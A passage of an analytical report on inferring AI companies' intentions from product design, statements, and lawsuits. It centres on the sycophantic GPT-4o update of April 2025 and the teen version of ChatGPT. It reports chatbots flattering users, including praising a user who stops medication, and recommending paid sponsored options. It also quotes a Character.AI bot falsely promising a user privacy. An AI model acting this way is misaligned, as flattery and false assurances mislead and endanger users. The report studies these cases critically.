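The institute also found that ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33% of replies where help was called for before the launch and 23% after it. The share offering any professional resource went from 77% to 74%, a difference that chance could easily produce with 201 prompts. The share urging the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not be responsible for these changes. OpenAI says its larger-scale data shows more hotlines displayed to users under 18. Both findings could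 be right, because the number of hotlines displayed can also rise when more teenagers bring up a crisis.

None of this suggests that OpenAI wanted teenagers to become attached to ChatGPT, since it published a rule against that. The unchanged replies about friendship suggest that OpenAI either neglected a risk, by not checking whether the new rule had changed the model's behavior, or knowingly accepted it, by checking and launching anyway. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, told Axios that the launch felt like "a marketing announcement" without the engineering to back it up, which fits either explanation. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, so his organization isn't an obvious opponent of the company.

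The assessment also found a promise that OpenAI has kept but not made binding. Its help pages say that teenagers won't see ads, and the institute saw none on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds. But the privacy policy and other legal documents don't mention the promise. OpenAI could add it to them in one sentence. It may not have done so because it wants to be free to show teenagers ads later, or because its lawyers dislike making promises they don't have to.

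### When statements are the better guide

Outsiders cannot inspect a product's design before its release. In April 2026, for example, nobody could have worked out from the Claude app that Anthropic was holding back a more capable model because of its skill at cyberattacks. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's report.

Statements are also the better guide to choices that users can't see. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 models to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of them did. A traveler who saw only the recommendation wouldn't know that someone had paid for it, so the operator's policy on sponsorship would be more informative than the screen. An auditor can learn a little more from the product, since the paper found that a short request from the user almost eliminated the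 sponsored recommendations in ten open models and eliminated them in two from OpenAI.

Prompting a chatbot can't reveal how long the company stores a conversation or how its ad auction uses it. The privacy policy is then the best evidence available, although practices that outsiders can't see are the easiest to lie about. Such a statement deserves trust mainly when somebody could catch a lie. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* suggests that regulators require independent audits of AI advertising, which would let auditors check OpenAI's promise about its answers.

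Finally, a promise that would hurt a company to break can predict its product's future better than the current design does. In early February 2026, neither ChatGPT nor Claude showed ads, so an observer could predict which would have them by spring from the companies' statements but not from the products. OpenAI had announced in January that it would start testing ads within weeks, whereas Anthropic had just promised to keep Claude free of ads, a promise that competitors and journalists would remember.

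### Safety features that serve as statements

A company can also build a feature mainly so that it can cite the feature publicly. An auditor should give such a feature about as much weight as a press release.

ChatGPT's teen version is useful to OpenAI's defense against lawsuits, however well it works. OpenAI already faced at least a dozen lawsuits over delusions, self-harm and suicide when the institute published its results on October 7 (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). Eight states sued on October 14. They allege that OpenAI won users' trust by designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that it misled the public about safety. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack (Stanciuc, 2026, *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to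 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that everything in the complaints may date from before the teen version.

That gives OpenAI a motive, but fear of lawsuits can also produce perfectly good safety features. A few checks help tell them apart.

A company may announce a feature before it is available. OpenAI said on August 18 that it was adding alerts about eating disorders, and they went live on September 10. "Adding" was honest enough, but parents who read the announcement in August would probably have assumed the alerts were already working.

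Another is how many people use it, and whether the company counts them. The alerts reach only parents who have created an account and linked it to their child's. The child has to agree, and can unlink at any time. If only one teenager in fifty had a linked account (an invented figure), the alerts would do nothing for the other forty-nine, however well they worked. Among the things outsiders don't know, the institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists how many accounts are linked and how often the system fails to send an alert. OpenAI could easily count the linked accounts, and would have a good reason to publish the number if it were high.

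There is also evidence that OpenAI cares about more than appearances. It published detailed rules for how its models should treat users under 18, and began including tests of teen safety in the reports it releases with new models. Those rules allowed the institute to show that ChatGPT was breaking them, a risk that a company concerned only with appearances could have reduced by making vaguer promises.

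## A reading checked against inside accounts: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outsiders who infer a company's priorities from its product rarely learn whether they were right. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an exception because two inside accounts followed it. OpenAI published an explanation on May 2. That November, the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) described how the company had chosen the update, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

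### What users saw and what they concluded

On Friday, April 25, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users immediately began complaining that ChatGPT praised everything. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) described a more worrying exchange, in which a user said he was going to stop taking his medication and ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you".

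Many people concluded that OpenAI had built in the flattery to keep them using the product. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, called this "strategic" explanation the more likely one. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) reported a technology writer's view that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement".

The flattery was weak evidence for this reading, because training on people's approval can produce flattery whatever the developer wants. ChatGPT also had no advertisements in April 2025, so OpenAI had more reason to want people to visit often than to chat for longer, since frequent visitors are presumably more likely to subscribe.

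Comparing the product with OpenAI's statements gave a clearer result. Fortune pointed out that the new personality conflicted with the rule against sycophancy in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI had published a major revision of the Spec ten weeks before the update (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). The rule was testable, came before the update and covered the same product, so the conflict was real. But it could mean either that OpenAI didn't take the rule seriously or that training had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach a model to break the rules, which the company treats as "a serious bug".

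Some outsiders tried to find the layer responsible. The programmer Simon Willison compared leaked copies of ChatGPT's system prompt from before and after OpenAI's first fix (Willison, 2025). The old prompt included "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one had an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The old phrase was not the cause, though it looked like it, especially since an OpenAI employee had just written that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects". Willison later added that OpenAI had ruled out the phrase, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer.

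The new prompt was the better clue, because it told the model not to flatter, which suggests that the flattery came from training. Anyone who had saved earlier copies of the prompt could also have seen that the suspicious phrase was there before the problem began.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what that meant.

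OpenAI trains each update of ChatGPT on examples of ideal responses, then with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

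To see how this can happen, suppose (with invented numbers) that an honest reply about the cereal cafe scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on the primary signal | Weight on thumbs | Honest reply's total | Flattering reply's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training favors the flattering reply once thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry more than 37.5% of the total weight. Whoever changes that weight may only want the model to learn from users' complaints. OpenAI added the signal for a similar reason, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

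OpenAI's checks before the launch produced conflicting evidence. Its fixed tests of skills and behavior had good results, but none of these tests that it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said its behavior "felt" slightly off.

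OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, it could see that there was a problem with the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

Much of this account is credible because it embarrasses OpenAI, which had little to gain by inventing testers whose doubts it had overruled. The account is less reliable as a complete record. OpenAI said its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", among other things, which Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, took to mean engagement time. But OpenAI didn't say what the usage patterns for this update had shown.

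### What employees told the Times

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the newspaper that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial among researchers, who didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

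Engineers made many versions of the April update and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. The version that won in A/B testing became known as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team said HH felt off: it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released HH despite this criticism.

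This way of choosing an update can favor flattery even if nobody wants it. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares the method to a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a response earns 1 or 0 and the model changes only after a 1. A company that releases an update only if retention improves is doing much the same thing on a larger scale, whatever the engineers intended.

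Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company builds five versions that differ at random and releases the one with the highest daily return. On average, the best of five is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If flattery and daily return have a correlation of 0.5, the winner will be about 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the average version. After five rounds, each starting from the last winner, the chatbot will be nearly three standard deviations more flattering than at the start. OpenAI considered more than return visits when it picked HH, and there is no evidence that it picked its earlier updates this way. But the example shows how a company can select for return visits and get flattery as a by-product.

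Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, repeated to the Times the company's defense that return visits show that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, and some of HH's users may have come back because it was better at science or coding. But the defense fits HH poorly, because OpenAI withdrew it within days even though it was the version that did best on daily return. Return visits can measure usefulness only if the company also checks why people return.

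### Did anyone raise sycophancy before the launch?

The two accounts differ on what staff noticed about sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI wrote that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this happened before the decision to launch.

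Both accounts could be true. A discussion on Slack may not count as part of hands-on testing, and whoever wrote OpenAI's explanation may not have known about the channel. The disagreement could also be partly about words. A tester who complained in April that the model gushed over users was describing sycophancy, but might have called it a problem of tone. By November people knew the episode as the sycophancy scandal, which could have affected how the employees remembered it. The article doesn't date the channel, so the first message in it would be the best evidence.

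The answer affects how harshly to judge the managers who approved HH. If the channel came first and they knew about it, they launched a model their own specialists considered sycophantic. If not, they knew only that something seemed wrong, and they didn't wait to find out what. Either way, measured approval from users outweighed the doubts of the OpenAI staff employed to judge the model's manner.

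### The version that OpenAI restored

Most public criticism concerned HH, which was fully available for only a few days. GG, the earlier version that OpenAI restored in its place, matters more. OpenAI described GG as having "more balanced responses". But before the rollback was complete, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of those updates. It dated from March and had improved ChatGPT's math, science and coding. OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further.

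Returning to the last version is a normal response to an emergency. OpenAI also adjusted GG's system prompt, but it knew that this was a weak remedy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model that replaced GPT-4o in August, notes that changing a system prompt has a more limited effect than further training.

OpenAI had also received warnings in March, when Altman and other leaders got a surge of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of distress. Allan Brooks's transcripts left open whether OpenAI had neglected the risk or accepted it. If the company wasn't looking for signs of distress in May 2025, neglect fits his case better.

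The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. These cases don't show how much of the harm came from flattery, and HH can't account for a crisis that began months before or after it. Still, several lawsuits now rely on the episode.

### Placing each decision

No single finding about intent covers the whole episode.

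| Element | Best-supported finding | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Not shown to be an optimization target | A memo recommending HH because it praised users |
| Daily return | Probably a target in April, and clearly one by October | Records showing that it played no part in choosing HH |
| The effect of the thumbs signal | Neglected risk | A test for sycophancy that OpenAI ran before the launch |
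| HH's sycophancy at launch | Neglected risk on OpenAI's account, accepted cost on the employees' | The date of the first message in the Slack channel, and a list of who read it |
| GG's sycophancy after the rollback | Accepted cost | Tests from that week showing that the new system prompt had removed most of it |
| Users in distress | Neglected risk | Proof that OpenAI was already searching for such conversations |

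None of these looks like an accident. A researcher identified the danger of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was working on its own tests but had not finished them.

Sargeant's test from the discussion of Beer's maxim also suggests that flattery wasn't the aim. If OpenAI's managers could have had HH's return rate without the gushing, they would surely have taken it. How much of that return rate they would have given up to get rid of the gushing is a harder question, and the amount changed with the circumstances. They gave up HH after two days of public ridicule. They kept GG for its skills, then in August replaced it with GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users complained that it was cold.

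Then, in October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack said he told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was therefore an explicit optimization target. The memo doesn't show that OpenAI meant to reach the goal through flattery, since a company can also gain daily users by attracting new people or making its product faster. It also doesn't prove what managers wanted in April.

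### What outsiders could have known

An auditor with no inside source could have measured how much more ChatGPT flattered people by asking it the same few hundred questions before and after April 25. The auditor could also have learned from the Model Spec that OpenAI had said it didn't want this, and found evidence in the replacement system prompt that training was the cause.

The same questions would have been most useful after the rollback, when an auditor could have used them to check whether the restored version still flattered people. Altman's remark about the last two updates was a good reason to check. An auditor who kept testing would have been slower to conclude that OpenAI wouldn't tolerate sycophancy, even though its quick retreat looked like good evidence of that.

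Nobody could have learned about the new reward signal, the A/B results, the testers' doubts or the reason for keeping GG by testing the product. OpenAI disclosed the first three within a week. How much daily return mattered in choosing HH, and why OpenAI kept GG, came out only because employees talked to reporters, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The mix of sources helps because approved speakers have reason to protect the company, while former employees may have grievances. Points on which several people agree therefore deserve more weight than the single account of the tone team's reaction to HH.

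The popular inference was about half right. OpenAI did give a lot of weight to usage numbers, but no source has described anyone there asking for flattery. According to the employees, OpenAI overrode its own testers' doubts and released the version that brought users back, but nobody outside the company had the evidence to say so in April 2025.

### How later models changed

OpenAI reduced sycophancy in GPT-5 with the same technique that had caused the problem, training on a reward signal. This time it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as the signal. OpenAI reported that sycophancy on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model. It also reported that in early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Kirgis and colleagues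 still found frequent flattery in GPT-5. But a drop of this size within about three months shows that OpenAI could greatly reduce the behavior once it made this a training goal.

Evidence about the models since then is less direct. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant 84%. Compliance improved overall, but these figures combine sycophancy with everything from following instructions to writing style, and some of the rules used to test GPT-4o were written after OpenAI trained it. In September 2026, TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reported that some users found the flattery as bad as ever. The reporter's five tests suggested otherwise, but they were too few to settle the matter.

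The Model Spec now commits OpenAI to optimizing responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is weaker than OpenAI's January 2026 promise not to optimize for time spent, because OpenAI decides which time is beneficial. HH shows why that is hard to judge, since the A/B results before its launch would have made any extra use look beneficial.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It may well run them, since it mentioned them again in March 2026, but it doesn't always publish the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August report on ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy. It does include a related test, in which simulated users try to get the model to encourage emotional reliance. GPT-5.6 Sol followed OpenAI's policy in 96.1% of its replies, down from 98.9% for the previous model. OpenAI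 did not count the decline as statistically significant.

It did report a significant decline on a similar test about self-harm, from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses and that it would keep monitoring. In May 2025 it had committed to blocking launches over worrying signs "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The August decision doesn't clearly break that commitment, because OpenAI never promised to stop a release over every lower score. The evidence from real users was also better this time, because OpenAI had looked for harmful replies and not just for approval. Still, OpenAI again gave more weight to results from live use than to a warning from another kind of test. A list of the launches it has delayed or canceled since May 2025 because of such a warning would show how much its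 priorities have changed.

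## How courts and regulators use design as evidence of intent

A court can order a company to hand over records such as a list of the launches it delayed over safety warnings. But it can often rule against the company without such records, because many legal claims about harmful design don't depend on what the company intended.

### What has to be proved

Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI covers most of this range. The state's Attorney General makes ten claims about ChatGPT, including those in the table below. The last column gives the least blameworthy of the four findings about intent that could be enough for each claim.

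| Claim | What Florida has to show, in outline | Least blameworthy finding that could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary users expect, its risks outweigh its benefits, or a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm | Possibly even an accident |
| Deceptive practice | A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Possibly even an accident |
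| Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and this caused foreseeable harm | Neglected risk |
| Civil penalties for unfair or deceptive practices | OpenAI knew or should have known that the practice was unfair or deceptive | Neglected risk |
| Gross negligence | OpenAI consciously disregarded an exceptional danger | Accepted cost |

Florida does not have to prove for any of these claims that OpenAI wanted people to come to harm or that it optimized for long conversations. Florida also alleges fraud over OpenAI's public statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". Proving fraud normally requires showing that the speaker knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Florida alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but proving only that it should have known may not be enough.

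A "willful" violation in these cases need not be deliberate. Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law, which covers any case where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company that never checked whether its chatbot encouraged self-harm could therefore be a willful violator. Oregon's law defines the word in much the same way, and the state used it when suing OpenAI in November, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

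In a deception case, a court compares a company's words with its product, as an auditor would, but it asks whether the words would mislead a reasonable person rather than whether the company meant them. A law about a specific design can also leave out motive. In the Amazon Prime case, the question left for trial was whether canceling was "simple", not why Amazon had designed the process that way.

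Lawyers still have good reasons to argue about motive. A company that set out to increase something has usually measured it, so proof of a target is often also proof of knowledge. Gross negligence and punitive damages also require more than carelessness. Jurors presumably find it easier to punish a company that wanted the harmful behavior than one that failed to test for it.

### Grokster: three facts that showed purpose

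In copyright law, a company's purpose can decide whether it is liable. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), film studios and record companies sued Grokster and StreamCast, which gave away file-sharing software, over music and films that the software's users had copied. The Supreme Court's unanimous opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", as shown by its own words or other active steps.

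The Court had ruled for Sony in 1984, after film studios sued over its video recorder. Under that decision, a court can't presume an intent to infringe solely from the design or distribution of a product with substantial lawful uses, even if the maker knows some customers will use it illegally. *Grokster* left that rule in place but let courts consider other evidence of intent.

Three facts persuaded the Court that Grokster and StreamCast had an unlawful purpose:

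- They courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright holders had sued. StreamCast built a Napster-compatible program to reach them, and one of its executives wrote of being ready to "capture the flood" of users if a court shut Napster down. Grokster arranged for people searching the web for "Napster" to find its own site.
- Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast even turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and blocked the internet addresses of organizations it suspected of monitoring.
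- Both earned their money from advertising, so they gained from heavy use, and most of the use was infringing.

The Court treated the pursuit of Napster's users as the main evidence of intent and the missing filters as adding to its significance. It wrote that the advertising revenue alone would not justify an inference of intent. That is sensible, because nearly every free product with advertisements earns more when people use it more.

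StreamCast had also drafted advertisements aimed at Napster users. In one, it asked where they had gone when "the lights went off". The record didn't show whether StreamCast ever ran them, but the Court used them anyway because they helped show what the company was trying to do. A draft that nobody outside a company saw can therefore be better evidence of purpose than the finished product.

Under footnote 12 of the opinion, a court can't hold a company liable merely because its product lacks safeguards against infringement, if the product has substantial lawful uses and there is no other evidence of intent.

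Critics question why the Court counted the missing filters at all if, as this footnote says, the absence of a filter can't prove an unlawful purpose on its own. The odds calculation partly answers them by showing that weak evidence can still strengthen a case built on other evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies with an unlawful purpose are twice as likely as others to build no filter. If the other evidence puts the probability of an unlawful purpose at 5%, the missing filter raises it only to about 10%, but if the other evidence puts it at 60%, the missing filter raises it to 75%.

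The criticism is still partly right. A developer deciding whether to build a filter can't tell how a court will interpret the decision, because that may depend on emails its sales staff write later. The developer may also have an innocent reason for not building one. Justice Stephen Breyer noted in a separate opinion that the studios thought filtering was easy, while several apparently disinterested computer science professors agreed with Grokster that it wasn't.

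The Court held that the lower courts had been wrong to rule for the companies without a trial. It sent the case back without making a final finding of liability.

### Cox: knowing is not intending

In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed this area of law further. Cox Communications, an internet provider, kept serving subscribers whose accounts copyright holders had repeatedly reported for illegal downloads. A jury awarded the copyright holders $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains why all nine justices rejected that verdict. Contributory infringement, or responsibility for someone else's copying, requires intent. Seven justices held that intent can be shown only by proving that the company induced the infringement or tailored its service to it.

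Knowingly accepting a harm is therefore not enough to establish intent in copyright cases like this one. Cox knew that some of its customers were infringing and kept collecting their monthly fees, but the Supreme Court held that it didn't intend them to infringe. This fits the approach of judging a company's intent by its decisions. Pricing mattered in the appeals court, which had already found that Cox didn't profit directly from the infringement because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online.

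Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent, but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting. The Congressional Research Service notes that the decision will make it harder to hold AI companies liable when their users generate infringing material.

*Grokster* and *Cox* are copyright cases, so they don't settle what Florida has to prove about self-harm or Oregon about misleading parents. Each state's consumer protection law sets its own standard. OpenAI would need legal authority to use footnote 12 outside copyright in defense of a missing age check, and a state would need the same to use *Grokster*'s three facts against a chatbot.

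### The social media verdicts

Juries have examined claims of addictive design more thoroughly in cases about social media than in cases about AI. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. The same week, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The companies disputed the verdicts.

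Neither the consumer protection claim nor the negligence claim required proof that Meta wanted to harm anyone. Under California law, the punitive damages required proof of malice, oppression or fraud, but malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. Conscious disregard is closer to tolerating harm than to optimizing for it.

The Los Angeles jurors saw evidence from Meta's internal documents that no outside tester could have collected. In emails from 2014 and 2015, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set goals of increasing the time people spent on its apps by double-digit percentages. He testified that the company had since dropped goals of that kind. The emails are about as direct as evidence of an optimization target can be, but they cover only those years, and the target was time spent rather than addiction. Another document contained the argument that Meta had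 to bring people in as "tweens" to win them as teenagers. It shows that Meta wanted young users, as most companies in its position would, but not that it knew its products would hurt them.

### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026 California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland. Less than ten days after the trial began, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta agreed to pay, to restrict teenagers' late-night access and to limit their daily time on its apps. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

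News reports gave different totals for Meta's settlement with the states. On the day of the announcement, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reported $17 billion and 47 states. A few hours later, *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (Associated Press, 2026) reported up to $18 billion and nearly every state. *Meta settles 29-state youth case for up to $16.68bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) took its maximum of $16.68 billion from court papers.

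Much of the difference comes from whether a report uses the guaranteed amount or the maximum, either of which is fair. According to Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, the states are guaranteed $12.1 billion, and Meta will pay another $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube accept matching terms. The reports also cover different groups of states. The $16.68 billion figure is for a case brought by 29 states, so the larger totals probably include money for states outside it. These explanations don't account for every discrepancy. For example, Gioino's two amounts add up to $17.4 billion, while Bansal and Hendrix give a maximum of $17.1 billion.

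Even a payment of this size doesn't establish what Meta intended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta's lawyers thought it had an 85% chance of winning, but that losing would cost $120 billion. The expected loss would be $18 billion, so a company that believed itself innocent could reasonably pay that much to avoid the risk. For similar reasons, U.S. federal courts don't accept a settlement as proof that the disputed claim was valid.

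Officials' announcements of settlements can obscure the difference between an allegation and a finding. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* describes the agreement as resolving claims that Meta "intentionally misled the public". The states alleged this, but no judge or jury in the Oakland trial decided whether it was true. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) calls the settlement "proposed" because a court still had to approve it.

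The conditional payment may be better evidence of Meta's priorities than the total. Meta agreed to pay billions more if TikTok and YouTube, its two main rivals, accept similar terms, which suggests that it expects to lose teenagers to them if it alone limits their time. If so, Meta still values that time highly. But the condition may also be a bargaining tactic or a way to put public pressure on the two companies. Either way, it is evidence of what Meta wants now, not what it wanted when it designed the features.

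### The Character.AI cases

The first prominent lawsuits over chatbot design concerned Character.AI. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that it had designed its characters to draw him into a harmful attachment. Character.AI said it took users' safety seriously and argued in court that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech.

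In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. This distinction resembles the one between the layers of a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly on the product side, since someone decided how people would sign up. A character's declaration of love is harder to place, because it is an expression that may also result from how the company trained the model.

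Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided what the design showed about the company's intentions. In October Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, which normally pauses private lawsuits against a company. Giella notes allegations in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged sexual conversations and talk of self-harm with minors. When Character.AI removed open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025, it called the step extraordinary and more conservative than its peers' actions.

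Character.AI offered its models, training data and users' private chats for sale or license in its bankruptcy, with an auction scheduled for December 1, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). About 40 attorneys general objected. Their filing quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and told a tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me".

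A model probably generated that promise, so it is poor evidence that anyone at Character.AI planned to deceive people about privacy. But a state that sues for deception may only need to show that the promise was likely to mislead a reasonable user. The sale is also poor evidence of the company's original aims, because a bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors and may sell records it never meant to sell when it collected them.

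### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC can demand internal information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after launch.

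These are the right questions for distinguishing between the findings about intent. An answer about how a company approves characters could show who made a decision and what they hoped to gain. An answer about testing could show whether the company neglected a risk or knowingly accepted it. But the companies write the answers themselves and have an interest in how they sound, so the documents behind the answers would be more informative.

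Studies of this kind are slow. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff published their report in September 2024. A chatbot study that took as long would appear in mid-2029. By then most of the products it described would be gone, though it could still show how companies made decisions in 2025.

### The states against OpenAI

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Seven of them (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits on October 14. The states allege that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately, Fortune reported. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents.

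Harm can be foreseeable even if OpenAI didn't foresee it, so an allegation of foreseeable harm supports a finding that the company neglected a risk. This is easier to prove than that it planned the harm. The states also accuse OpenAI of pursuing profit recklessly, a claim about its priorities that they will need internal records to support.

Oregon sued OpenAI on November 17, seeking at least $2.035 billion. The October suits may rest entirely on events before the teen version of ChatGPT, but Oregon's complaint also covers that version. It alleges that users can easily get around the teen version's protections and that the teen version failed to alert parents when young users raised subjects such as suicide. If Oregon proves this, these failures will be more useful for judging intent than older ones, because OpenAI had received many warnings by the time it launched the teen version.

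In the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield accuses OpenAI of knowing that ChatGPT harms children and failing to fix it, which would mean OpenAI accepted the harm. The announcement also describes the app as "designed to provide a human-like experience, hooking kids into emotional dependence". This wording alleges that OpenAI chose the human-like experience and that dependence resulted, but it doesn't quite allege that OpenAI wanted the dependence.

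OpenAI has answered the October and November suits in nearly identical terms. According to OPB, the company said it would keep working with experts and adding safeguards, and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. It also said it wants policies that apply to the whole AI industry. This reply describes what OpenAI has built since the problems emerged, but not what it was trying to achieve before then. Its August 2025 statement that ChatGPT's goal "isn't to hold your attention" more directly denies the motive the states allege.

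### Testing one of Florida's inferences

The Florida Attorney General goes further than Oregon and alleges a purpose behind the human-like design. The argument has four steps:

1. ChatGPT calls itself "I", imitates emotion and presents itself as a friend.
2. People therefore trust it, share more with it and talk for longer.
3. Longer conversations give OpenAI more training data and lead users to buy more expensive subscriptions.
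4. OpenAI designed ChatGPT this way in order to get those benefits.

The evidence for the second step is fairly good but not conclusive. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers, people spent more time with an expressive voice than with text but didn't become more dependent on it.

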